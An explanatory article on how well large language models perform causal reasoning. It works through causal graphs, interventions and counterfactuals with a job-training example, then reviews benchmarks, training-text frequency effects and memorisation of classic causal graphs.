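# GPT-4 and causal reasoning: causal discovery, counterfactuals and social-science data

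## Causal graphs, interventions and counterfactuals

Causal reasoning means working out what causes what, and using that knowledge to predict the result of an action or explain something that has already happened. Economists, epidemiologists and other scientists have formal rules for it, because a correlation between two things fits several different causal explanations. Since 2023, researchers have also studied how well large language models (hereafter "models") do it. These are computer systems that predict and produce text. *Causality for Large Language Models* (Wu, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) describes how developers usually train them. A network with billions of adjustable numbers first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of books, websites and academic papers. Its developers then refine it with worked examples and human ratings of its answers.

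Much of this work began with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. That year Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published a Microsoft Research study that tested GPT-4 and its predecessors on a series of benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers, or programs that generate them, used to score different systems in the same way. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), the study covered causal discovery (working out which variables cause which), counterfactual reasoning and event causality. They claimed that models beat the best earlier methods at several of these tasks. Ma (2024), in *Causal Inference with Large Language Model*, reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat those methods on standard causal discovery datasets using the names of the variables, and also made notable gains on "what if" questions. Scores reached 97% on pairs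 of variables and 92% on everyday counterfactual questions, according to Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *Large Language Models and Causal Inference in Collaboration*. GPT-4 is now an old model. In October 2026 Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

A high score is good evidence of causal reasoning only if there is no easier way to get the same answers. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, collected 39 datasets and tasks and concluded that a model could probably solve many of them by recalling facts. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on superficial features of the questions in one popular generated benchmark, and it scored 87% on average. To judge such results,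 one has to know what a correct causal answer requires.

### Graphs, equations and the third variable

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from A to B means that A directly causes B, and no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. Each graph goes with a set of structural equations. In Ma's definition, every variable inside the system has one equation, V = f(pa, U), where pa stands for the variable's direct causes and U for influences from outside the system. In the simplest version, a variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus random noise, and each weight is the size of an effect. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has often pointed out, including in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), that ordinary algebra cannot express the fact that rain causes mud and mud does not cause rain.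 Structural equations express this by including rain in the equation for mud but leaving mud out of the equation for rain.

Take an invented job-training scheme. Half of the population has prior schooling (Z = 1). Of these people 80% take the training (X = 1), against 20% of everyone else. Among people with schooling, the chance of a good wage (Y = 1) is 0.7 with training and 0.6 without it. Among people without schooling it is 0.4 and 0.3. The graph has three arrows, Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y, and one set of equations that produces these numbers is:

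- X = 1 if U<sub>X</sub> < 0.2 + 0.6Z
- Y = 1 if U<sub>Y</sub> < 0.3 + 0.3Z + 0.1X

Here U<sub>X</sub> and U<sub>Y</sub> are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, one pair for each person. They stand for motivation, luck, health and whatever else the graph leaves out.

Schooling is a *confounder* in this graph, meaning a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. People with more schooling take more training and would earn more even without it, so training appears to raise earnings more than it does.

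A *mediator* sits on the path from cause to effect. If training led to a certificate and employers paid more to people who held it, the certificate would be a mediator, and comparing only people with the same certificate would remove part of training's effect on pay. Mediators can also make test questions ambiguous. Yang and colleagues note that if A causes B and B causes C, but the graph has no arrow from A to C, then "Does A cause C?" has two defensible answers: yes, because A is an indirect cause, and no, because it is not a direct one.

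A *collider* is a common effect of two variables. Suppose half of all job applicants have training, half have a relative in the firm, the two are unrelated, and the firm hires anyone with at least one of them. Among the people it hires, everybody without training has a relative there, while only half of those with training do. Training and family ties are therefore negatively correlated in this group, only because the analyst excluded applicants who weren't hired. Controlling for a collider can create the same kind of correlation, so adding control variables can make an analysis less accurate.

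### Why data alone leave the direction open

Without schooling, the example has only two variables, training and wages. In this population, 32% of people have both training and a good wage, 32% have neither, and each of the two mixed groups makes up 18%. Nobody can recover the direction of causation from two such variables without further assumptions, because the same joint distribution factors both as P(X)P(Y|X), which fits X → Y, and as P(Y)P(X|Y), which fits Y → X (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025, *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*). In the example, even the numbers match, since half of the people have training and 64% of those earn a good wage, while half earn a good wage and 64% of those have training.

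*A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) raises a further possibility, that X and Y have an unobserved common cause and no arrow between them. A hidden coin toss would produce the same table if training and wages each independently matched the coin about 76% of the time. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise but would not rule out any of the three explanations.

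When the data fit both causal directions equally well, extra assumptions can determine which variable is the cause. One family of methods assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. The analyst predicts Y from X, checks whether the errors are independent of X, and then repeats the test with X and Y swapped. Usually only one direction passes, but if the relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed, both pass and the method gives no answer. Experts can also supply the direction from their knowledge of the subject, and a model trained on a large amount of text might help with this.

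With three variables, the data start to rule out some graphs. In the chain A → B → C, A and C correlate, but the correlation disappears among cases with the same value of B. The reversed chain C → B → A and the fork A ← B → C imply the same pattern. In the collider A → B ← C, A and C are unrelated in the whole population but become related among cases with the same value of B. Data can therefore distinguish the collider from the other three graphs, but can't distinguish those three from one another. Statisticians call graphs that imply the same independences *Markov equivalent*. Two graphs are equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and share the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no arrow between them. An algorithm that relies only on independences therefore often leaves a set of candidate graphs that differ in the direction of some arrows.

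### One example at three levels

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) labels seeing, doing and imagining. Applied to the training scheme they look like this:

| Level | Question | Expression | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | How much more often do people with training earn a good wage? | P(Y=1 \| X=1) − P(Y=1 \| X=0) | 0.28 |
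| Intervention | How much would training everybody, rather than nobody, raise the share with a good wage? | P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) − P(Y=1 \| do(X=0)) | 0.10 |
| Counterfactual | This person has schooling, training and a good wage. Would the wage have been poor without the training? | P(Y<sub>X=0</sub>=0 \| X=1, Y=1, Z=1) | between 14% and 57% |

At the level of association, each group's chance of a good wage is a weighted average of the chances with and without schooling. Of the people with training, 80% have schooling, so their chance is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. Of the people without training, 20% have schooling, so their chance is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.36. The gap is 0.28.

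An intervention, written do(X = 1), sets training to 1 regardless of schooling. It replaces the equation for X with a constant, which removes the arrow from schooling to training and leaves the equation for wages unchanged. Half of all people have schooling, so if everyone gets the training, the chance of a good wage is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. If nobody gets it, the chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The effect of training is therefore 0.10, and the remaining 0.18 of the observed gap comes from schooling.

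This calculation is a case of *backdoor adjustment*. A backdoor path is any path between X and Y that begins with an arrow pointing into X, here X ← Z → Y. If a set of measured variables blocks every such path and contains no effect of X, the analyst can compute the result of an intervention from ordinary observations:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ<sub>z</sub> P(Y | X, z) P(z)

The adjusted rate differs from the observed rate only in how it weights the schooling groups. It uses each group's share of the whole population, P(z), instead of its share among people with a given training status, P(z | X).

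The counterfactual question is about one person, so the answer must be consistent with what has already happened to that person. The usual procedure keeps the outside influences the same in the actual and imagined cases. In the equations above, a person with schooling and training earns a good wage if U<sub>Y</sub> is below 0.7. Without training, the same person would need a U<sub>Y</sub> below 0.6. Among people with schooling, training and a good wage, one in seven has a U<sub>Y</sub> between 0.6 and 0.7, so the probability that training was necessary for the good wage is about 14%.

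Those equations are not the only ones that fit. Suppose that people without training earn a good wage when U<sub>Y</sub> is *above* 0.7 − 0.3Z, while the rule for people with training stays the same. Every probability in the example is unchanged. Yet among 100 people with schooling, the individual fates differ a great deal:

| | Good wage either way | Only with training | Only without training | Neither |
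|---|---|---|---|---|
| First equations | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Second equations | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

In both rows, 70 people earn a good wage with training and 60 without. No experiment could distinguish the rows, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the training. But of the 70 who earn a good wage with training, 10 do so because of the training in the first row and 40 (57%) in the second.

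*Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, originally from 2000) derives general limits on the *probability of necessity*, the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Without confounding, it lies between max(0, p₁ − p₀)/p₁ and min(p₁, 1 − p₀)/p₁, where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of the outcome with and without the cause. For people with schooling, the limits are 0.1/0.7 and 0.4/0.7. Tian and Pearl also prove that these limits can't be narrowed without stronger assumptions. One such assumption is monotonicity, which here means that training never prevents anyone from earning a good wage. The "only without training" column is then empty, and the probability of necessity equals the lower limit, 14%. Whether monotonicity is plausible depends on the case, since a course might keep someone from taking a better job.

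Civil courts ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act, and they have often treated a doubling of risk as the threshold for liability. Tian and Pearl show that, without confounding, a doubling of risk implies a probability of necessity of at least one half.

The levels are ordered. An answer to a counterfactual question also answers the related question about an intervention, but the reverse is not generally true. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) restates this point for each step of the hierarchy. Pearl concluded from it that a machine learning system that only fits observed data stays at the level of association, however large the data. The argument applies less cleanly to a model that learns from text, because text contains reports of experiments and disputes over what would have happened. Wu and colleagues grant that models can repeat causal relationships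 from the books and papers in their training material, but doubt that this reflects any understanding. Whether a model can also work out answers that nobody has written down has to be tested. *CausalEval* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tabulates 28 benchmarks, of which all involve association, seven involve counterfactuals and only three involve interventions. Causal discovery comes before all three levels, and Ma reports that some researchers call it "Rung 0".

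### Identification and estimation

A causal analysis has two steps, and both must succeed. *Identification* means showing that, under stated assumptions, an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine the effect. *Estimation* means computing the effect and its uncertainty from a finite sample. In Pearl's scheme, the analyst first uses a question and a graph to derive a formula, the estimand. If a formula exists, the analyst applies it to the data to obtain a number, the estimate; otherwise the procedure stops.

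The result of 0.10 depends on the graph, which cannot be tested with the data here. Every pair among the three variables has an arrow, so the graph implies no independence that a test could contradict. If Z were instead a diploma earned through the training, with the same numbers, the arrow would run X → Z and the diploma would be a mediator. The full effect of training would then be 0.28, and 0.10 would be only the part that does not pass through the diploma. Choosing between the two answers depends on knowing that *prior* schooling comes before training.

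If nobody had recorded schooling, the adjustment formula would be useless. Researchers in that position look for other research designs, such as difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time between groups, or they settle for a range. Take the share of the whole population who would earn a good wage with the training and not without it:

- Observational data on training and wages alone put the share between 0 and 64%, by a formula of Tian and Pearl's that *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) restates.
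- A randomised trial alone would put it between 10% and 55%.
- The two kinds of data together give 10% to 46%.
- Data on schooling bring the upper end down to 40%, an instance of the narrowing that Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived for background variables in general.

More recently, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) has tightened such ranges with graphs that are only partly known.

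Sample size affects how precisely an effect is estimated. In a sample of 1,000 people with the example's proportions, only 100 have schooling but no training, and another 100 have training but no schooling. Most of the uncertainty comes from these two small groups, and the 95% interval around the adjusted effect of 0.10 runs from roughly 0.03 to 0.17. With 100,000 people, it shrinks to about 0.09 to 0.11. The interval around the unadjusted gap also narrows, from about 0.22–0.34 to 0.27–0.29, but it excludes the true effect at both sample sizes.

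## Telling cause from effect by the names of variables

In the simplest causal discovery task, a researcher names two related variables and asks which one causes the other. Altitude and temperature are the usual example. Carrying a thermometer up a mountain lowers its reading, but cooling the thermometer does not change its altitude. The question assumes that one variable causes the other, so random guessing is right half the time.

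GPT-4's best-known causal result is a score of 97% on this task, working from the names of the variables. Two statistical algorithms that worked from measurements had scored 63% and 66% on versions of the same collection of variable pairs.

### The Tübingen pairs and additive noise

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and elsewhere collected the pairs over several years. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) describes 100 pairs from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine, engineering and economics. By 2023 there were 108, according to *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023). Each pair has a table of measurements and a "true" direction. The collectors chose the directions from what they knew about the variables, and they do not guarantee that every one is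 correct.

The collectors wanted to find out whether an algorithm could recover the direction from the numbers alone. They made the problem easier by assuming that the two variables have no confounder, that neither affects the other in a loop, and that the way the data were gathered did not create the correlation. One family of algorithms then uses an *additive noise model*, Y = f(X) + E, where the noise E is independent of the cause X. Mooij and colleagues set out the procedure:

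1. Divide the measurements into two parts, or use the same measurements twice.
2. With the first part, fit one curve that predicts Y from X and another that predicts X from Y.
3. With the second part, subtract each prediction from the actual value to get the errors.
4. For each curve, measure how strongly the errors depend on the variable that went into the prediction.
5. Choose the direction in which this dependence is weaker.

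Suppose a plant gets 0, 1 or 2 units of fertiliser, and grows by the square of that number in centimetres, plus either 0 or 1 cm by chance. With no fertiliser it grows 0 or 1 cm, with one unit 1 or 2 cm, and with two units 4 or 5 cm. The best prediction of growth from fertiliser is therefore wrong by half a centimetre at every dose. If we predict the dose from growth instead, growth of 0, 2, 4 or 5 cm identifies the dose exactly, but growth of 1 cm could come from 0 units or 1 unit. The size of this error depends on the growth, so the algorithm labels fertiliser as the cause.

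A linear relationship with normal noise, the exception mentioned earlier, contains no such clue. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. Then X = Y/2 + a different noise, independent of Y, gives the same distribution of data.

Mooij and colleagues proved that, given enough data, one version of the procedure finds the right direction if an additive noise model fits in only one direction. Real data may not meet that condition. On the 100 pairs, the original additive-noise method was among the best they tested, with an accuracy of 63 ± 10%. They wrote that they would need more pairs to draw statistically significant conclusions.

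*Score-based Causal Learning in Additive Noise Models* (2013) reports a similar result for a related method, which got 66% of 81 pairs right. Some pairs come from the same dataset, so they are not fully independent tests. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) used 86 pairs and gave them different weights when calculating accuracy.

### What GPT-4's 97% measures

In the name-based version of the task, a researcher gives a model only the names of two variables, with no measurements, and asks it to choose between options or answer a yes-or-no question, such as "Does altitude cause temperature?" The 97% figure for GPT-4 appears in Liu and colleagues' survey.

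GPT-4's prompt contained the names of the variables but none of the data, so its answer would stay the same if every number in the altitude table were replaced with a random one. The additive-noise algorithm uses only the numbers. The collectors also used their understanding of the variables to write the answer key, and the names convey much of that understanding to a model. GPT-4's score is therefore evidence that it has useful background knowledge, which the algorithms had to do without, but not that it infers causes from data better than they do.

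Zečević and colleagues go further and call good scores on these pairs meaningless. One of their examples is pair 85, which links the week of measurement, from 1 to 14, to the protein content of cows' milk. It is hard to say what intervening on the week would mean. A model could also get this pair right with a simple rule, since nothing in the milk can change the date. This is a good objection to such pairs, but it does not apply to altitude and temperature, which Zečević and colleagues consider a reasonable pair.

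GPT-4 had probably seen the Tübingen pairs during training. *From Pre-training Corpora to Large Language Models* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which GPT-4 received part of a data table from the pairs and reproduced 61% of the rest. This doesn't show that GPT-4 also remembered which variable is the cause, but it makes the pairs a poor test of how GPT-4 would do on new ones.

The task also leaves out whether a correlation is causal, which is often the more important question. Mooij and colleagues point out that epidemiologists and economists usually know which direction is possible, and have to find out whether the correlation comes from a causal effect, a confounder or both. For example, countries with more storks have more births, probably because larger countries have more of each. A test that offers only "storks cause births" and "births cause storks" has no correct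 answer for this pair. Ma cites research that found models good at pairwise tasks but less reliable at determining whether a causal relationship exists.

### The causal parrots argument

Zečević and colleagues suggest how a language model could give correct causal answers without having a causal model of its own. Someone can learn that altitude lowers temperature by inferring it from measurements at many weather stations or by reading about it on Wikipedia. Language models learn it from text. One collection of text that Meta used to train its OPT model included more than six gigabytes of Wikipedia.

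Zečević and colleagues suggest that a language model could give correct causal answers because its training data may contain statements about causes. Their suggestion responds to Pearl's argument that fitting observed data never gets beyond association, which seems to rule out such answers.

They illustrate it with the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which they assume comes from national wealth. In a simplified version, each country tosses three fair coins, the third of which stands for wealth. A country eats a lot of chocolate if coins 1 and 3 land heads, and has many laureates if coins 2 and 3 do. A quarter of all countries then have many laureates, but half of those that eat a lot of chocolate do. It is impossible to tell from these figures alone what would happen if every country ate more chocolate. Anyone who has read that wealth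 causes both, and that chocolate does not cause Nobel prizes, can answer immediately that a quarter of countries would still have many laureates.

Zečević and colleagues use the term *meta* structural causal model for a system whose ordinary observations contain causal facts about another system. They conjecture that when a language model gives the right causal answer, the fact was in its training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. This would make the model a "causal parrot". Training texts also contain false causal claims, which would explain why language models are sometimes wrong.

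The conjecture is difficult to test. Zečević and colleagues list three requirements for a proof and consider two practically infeasible: identifying the source of the causal facts in the training text, and showing that repeating those facts is optimal for training. They could test only the third, whether models state causal facts. GPT-3, OPT and Luminous did so inconsistently, and they conclude that these models were weak parrots at best, because the models failed to repeat many facts that they should have encountered.

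Some of the paper's results do not fit the idea that models only recite facts. GPT-4 answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things such as "quab" and "blaong", and no training text states what a quab causes. It may have learned from text that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. Later tests without familiar names measure this ability more thoroughly.

Recalled knowledge can be useful to a scientist whether or not the model understands it. Srivastava and colleagues, who include Amit Sharma, a co-author of the 2023 Microsoft study, note that most scientific studies combine familiar variables with new ones. Even a model that only memorised facts could save the scientist time by filling in the arrows between the familiar variables.

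Zečević and colleagues agree that models can give researchers a head start. In 2024, Zečević and Sharma organised a workshop on whether models are simply causal parrots. According to AIhub, Emre Kıcıman, the 2023 study's first author, stressed there that models can be useful in applied work. Wan's 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, calls models "imperfect expert systems".

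A model would save researchers the most work by correctly recalling causal relationships that appear in only a few specialised papers. Researchers gain little when it recalls a well-known fact, such as that smoking causes lung cancer.

### How often a relationship appears in training text

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, so outsiders cannot count how often it mentions a causal relationship. Feng and colleagues used OLMo and BLOOM, two small models released with their training text. They counted phrases of the form "A causes B" and compared the counts with the models' answers. "Smoking causes lung cancer" appears 13,652 times in OLMo's training text, and "lung cancer causes smoking" 99 times. Across the relationships they checked, correct statements were on average 12 times as common as incorrect ones.

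For the direction task, they took 1,900 causal relationships from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge, and 814 from CauseNet, a database of causal claims from the web. They added a reversed copy of each one and sorted the relationships into groups by frequency. Groups with more mentions generally had higher accuracy:

| Model | ConceptNet | CauseNet |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 0.87 | 0.95 |
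| BLOOM | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 would mean that accuracy rises with every step up in frequency. They compare group averages, so frequency could be a much weaker predictor of whether a model gets any single question right.

Well-known relationships may also be easier to judge for other reasons, such as having a more clear-cut cause and effect. To check, Feng and colleagues set the frequency themselves. They made up 100 causal relationships between nonsense words such as "blaonge" and "goloneke", inserted each one 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 times into a set of 100,000 documents, and trained OLMo further on the result. Accuracy rose with each increase in frequency. This is much stronger evidence that repetition itself improves the answers, at least in a small model.

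When the documents contained 1,000 copies of the correct statement, OLMo tended to answer "yes" to the correct relationship less often as the number of copies of the reversed statement grew, up to 1,000. Explicit denials, of the form "X does not cause Y", had a similar effect.

Feng, Qu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *On the Reliability of Large Language Models for Causal Discovery*, the final version of the study, that models recognise frequent causal relationships well but have limited ability to generalise to new or rare ones. They also cite some evidence of the same problem in larger models. In earlier research, GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse on causal relationships between events after January 2022 than on those between earlier events.

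Short names also leave out circumstances that can change the answer. Rain may cause flooding during a monsoon in a city with poor drains, but not during a drizzle in a city with good ones. Feng and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to write situations that would strengthen or weaken known causal relationships. On one set of relationships, GPT-4o answered "yes" 87% of the time when it saw only the names, 96% when it also saw a strengthening situation and 35% when it saw a weakening one. The 13 people who judged the situations largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels, so these changes are mostly sensible.

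### Finding causal pairs in text

Computer scientists also use the term "pairwise causal discovery" for finding causal statements in a text, which is a different task from telling cause from effect by the names of two variables. *Benchmarking LLMs for Pairwise Causal Discovery in Biomedical and Multi-Domain Contexts* (Anuyah, Shajee-Mohan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models on material from 12 datasets, including medical texts, financial reports and news. In the detection task, a model classifies whether a passage states a causal relationship as a fact. In the extraction task, it copies out the words for the cause and the effect.

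Eight trained annotators prepared the answers, and the researchers kept only passages on which everyone agreed. "Smoking damages the lungs" counts as causal, but "Scientists believe X causes Y" does not, because it reports a belief. "The cause of the rash is unknown" does not count either, because it makes no causal claim even though it contains the word "cause". The researchers also varied whether the passage had a signal word such as "caused", whether the relationship spanned several sentences, and whether there was more than one cause-effect pair. They tried several prompts, including some with worked examples and some that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

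The best average score for detection was 49.6%, by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. For extraction it was 47.1%, by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The detection scores varied with the kind of passage:

| Model | Signal word, one sentence | No signal word, one sentence | Signal word, several sentences | No signal word, several sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 47.7% | 66.0% | 50.6% | 34.0% |
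| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 49.4% | 63.2% | 47.3% | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct | 25.5% | 43.0% | 23.1% | 15.5% |

When the text had no signal word, all 13 models did worse on relationships that spanned several sentences than on those within one. Anuyah and colleagues write that models generally did best on explicit, single-sentence relationships, but in their detection scores, 12 of the 13 models did better on single sentences without a signal word than on those with one. The likely reason is that the non-causal examples in the signal-word group contain misleading words like "cause", and models often mistook these examples for causal claims.

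Extracting cause-effect pairs was harder when a passage contained several. The Qwen model's score for explicit relationships within one sentence fell from 42.6% for passages with one pair to 23.9% for passages with more than one.

These scores partly measure whether a model gave a usable answer. With the simplest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 105 of the 729 items that tested signal words in single sentences. It got 58% of those right, or 8% of the full set. The DeepSeek model that led in detection scored 2.5% in extraction, and the researchers suggest that DeepSeek models often used up their output limit on reasoning before they reached an answer.

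Anuyah and colleagues compare the models' overall scores with the annotators' 95%, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 95% is the share of causal passages that the annotators recognised. By that measure, the leading DeepSeek model reached 91% on single sentences with signal words, using the simplest prompt. However, only 61% of the passages it labelled as causal were causal.

The benchmark included no closed models, and its newest model dates from May 2025. Developers have released much stronger models since. Confusing cause with effect was a minor problem among the models tested. The Qwen model swapped the two in about 4% of its extractions and gave no answer in 36%.

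## Recovering whole causal graphs, and the problem of memorised benchmarks

Researchers usually need a whole graph, because the right way to analyse two variables depends on how other variables relate to them, as with schooling in the job-training example. A graph of eleven variables has 55 pairs. A model that classified each pair correctly 97% of the time, as GPT-4 did on the Tübingen pairs, would get all 55 right about 19% of the time if its errors were independent.

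Graphs are also harder than this calculation suggests. In the Tübingen task one variable always causes the other, whereas most pairs in a typical graph have no arrow between them. A common test case is Asia, a small graph of medical knowledge about shortness of breath, which Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988. A visit to Asia can cause tuberculosis, and smoking can cause lung cancer and bronchitis. Tuberculosis and lung cancer each have an arrow to a variable that means "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which has arrows to an abnormal chest X-ray and to shortness of breath. Bronchitis also causes shortness of breath. The graph has eight variables and eight arrows, so 20 of its 28 pairs have no arrow.

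Researchers often score a proposed graph by its *precision*, the share of its arrows that are correct, and its *recall*, the share of the true arrows that it contains. The *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of the two, is twice the number of correct arrows divided by the number of proposed arrows plus the number of true ones. If a model proposes seven of Asia's eight arrows and no others, its precision is 1, its recall is 0.88 and its F1 score is 14/15, or 0.93.

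Large graphs tend to get lower F1 scores even from a model that judges every pair equally well. Suppose a model finds 90% of the true arrows and wrongly adds an arrow to 10% of the pairs that have none. Its scores on Asia and two larger medical graphs would be:

| Graph | Variables | Pairs | True arrows | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 28 | 8 | 0.84 |
| Child (heart disease in newborns) | 20 | 190 | 25 | 0.70 |
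| Neuropathic Pain | 221 | 24,310 | 770 | 0.36 |

In the largest graph, pairs without an arrow outnumber pairs with one by about 30 to one, so most of the arrows this model predicts are false.

### Direct and indirect causes

Smoking can cause shortness of breath, but the Asia graph has no direct arrow between them because the effect passes through lung cancer and bronchitis. If the graph left out those two diseases, an arrow from smoking to shortness of breath would be correct. Tench and Demeester (2026), in *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model-Averaging for Causal Discovery*, note that deciding whether a link is direct generally means considering every variable in the graph.

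Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, measured how often models get this wrong. They asked 12 open models whether one variable directly causes another, for every pair in six published graphs and in both directions. The newest models were from Google's Gemma 4 family, released in 2026. The models wrongly answered yes for 40% of the pairs with only an indirect link in the published graph, 36% of the pairs whose true arrow runs the other way, and 28% of the remaining pairs without an arrow. They were usually confident in these errors, and 81% of the indirect links they called direct came with a stated confidence of at least 80 out of 100.

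The models therefore proposed far too many arrows. On Munin1, a graph of 186 variables for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders, fewer than 2% of the proposed arrows were correct and the average F1 score was 0.03. Models with 31 to 72 billion parameters did no better on Munin1 than models with 4 to 14 billion. On a seven-variable version of Asia, the larger models had an average F1 score of 0.68.

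The form of the question made a big difference to some models. When Kumar and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B a separate yes-or-no question about each direction, it found 8% of the true arrows across four graphs. When they asked it to choose among the two directions and "no direct arrow", it found 80%. Precision stayed at about 15%, so the model also added many more false arrows. On Munin1, it added an arrow to 91% of the pairs that should have had none.

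Tench and Demeester asked gpt-5-nano, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, whether a causal link existed between two variables and, separately, which direction it ran. Across five graphs, the model was right about direction 93% of the time but about existence only 66% of the time. They asked about existence only when no more than half of their statistical algorithms had connected the two variables, so these pairs were probably harder than average. Still, the gap fits the earlier evidence that models are better at telling cause from effect than at deciding whether a causal relationship exists.

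### Pairwise questions and breadth-first search

The simplest way to get a causal graph from a model is to ask about every pair of variables. *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which each prompt describes two variables, A and B, and gives three options: changing A changes B, changing B changes A, or there is no causal relationship. A program assembles the answers into a graph. For *n* variables this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 prompts, which is 28 for Asia and 24,310 for Neuropathic Pain.

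The wording of these options ignores the difference between direct and indirect causes. In the Asia graph, a chain of one or more arrows leads from one variable to the other in 18 of the pairs, but only eight of these pairs have a direct arrow. A model that answered every question correctly would therefore propose 18 arrows and score only 0.62. GPT-4 proposed 20 arrows, seven of them correct, and scored 0.50, so much of its apparent error could come from the wording of the question.

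Jiralerspong and colleagues replaced the pairwise questions with a *breadth-first search*, a standard method of exploring a network outwards from its starting points. On Asia it works as follows:

1. The program gives the model descriptions of all eight variables and asks which ones no other variable affects. The correct answer is the visit to Asia and smoking, and the program puts both in a queue.
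2. The program takes the first variable from the queue, here the visit to Asia. It lists the arrows found so far and asks the model which variables this one causes. The correct answer is tuberculosis.
3. Before adding an arrow, the program checks whether it would complete a loop, and discards it if so.
4. Any effect that has not been in the queue before joins the end of it.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the queue is empty.

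The program prompts the model about each variable at most once, so the number of prompts is proportional to the number of variables. Asia needs nine prompts, and Neuropathic Pain needs at most 222.

With a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, breadth-first search scored 0.93 on Asia. It found seven of the eight true arrows, as many as the pairwise questions, but added no false ones. The best statistical algorithm scored 0.82 with 10,000 rows of data. On Child, breadth-first search scored 0.46, while the best statistical algorithm scored 0.58. On Neuropathic Pain, breadth-first search scored 0.35, and no statistical algorithm that could handle the graph scored above 0.08. These GPT-4 scores are slightly inflated, because Jiralerspong and colleagues tried four settings for the randomness of its answers and reported the best.

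Errors can accumulate during the search. *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study* (2026) points out that the procedure commits to each answer as it goes. If the model proposes a false arrow early, the program may later reject a true one because the two would form a loop. If the model never names a variable as a starting point or an effect, the program never prompts the model for what that variable causes.

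### How much models remember of the classic graphs

Asia and Child belong to a collection of graphs that come with bnlearn, a free software package. Most of them date from around the 1990s, and researchers have used them in papers ever since. A model might therefore reproduce one from memory. Srivastava and colleagues checked this in 2025 with three completion tests:

- **Missing variables.** GPT-4 received the name of a graph and some of its variables, and had to list the rest.
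- **Missing arrows.** GPT-4 received the name, all the variables and some of the arrows, and had to list the remaining arrows.
- **Missing part of the graph.** GPT-4 received the name, some of the variables and the arrows among them, and had to supply all the other variables and arrows.

They ran each test with 0%, 25%, 50% and 75% of the relevant variables or arrows filled in. With none filled in, the F1 scores were:

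| Graph | Number of variables | Variables, from the name alone | Arrows, from the name and all variables | Arrows, from the name alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Earthquake | 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Child | 20 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Alarm | 37 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.43 |

GPT-4 could reproduce the three smallest graphs almost perfectly. It got none of Asia's arrows when given only the name, but completed the graph once it was given a quarter of the variables. It recalled the larger graphs less completely. It could list the variables of Child and Alarm but got fewer than half of their arrows.

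The variable lists are better evidence of memorisation than the arrows, since nothing about the name "Asia" suggests bronchitis. A model that already has the variables could draw an arrow from smoking to lung cancer without having seen the graph. The scores are erratic. In two of the tests, GPT-4 had to list Asia's variables from the name alone, and it scored 0.75 and 0.25. On Alarm, its score for the missing arrows fell from 0.49 to 0.00 as Srivastava and colleagues gave it more of the graph's arrows, although a model that remembered the graph should have found the task easier.

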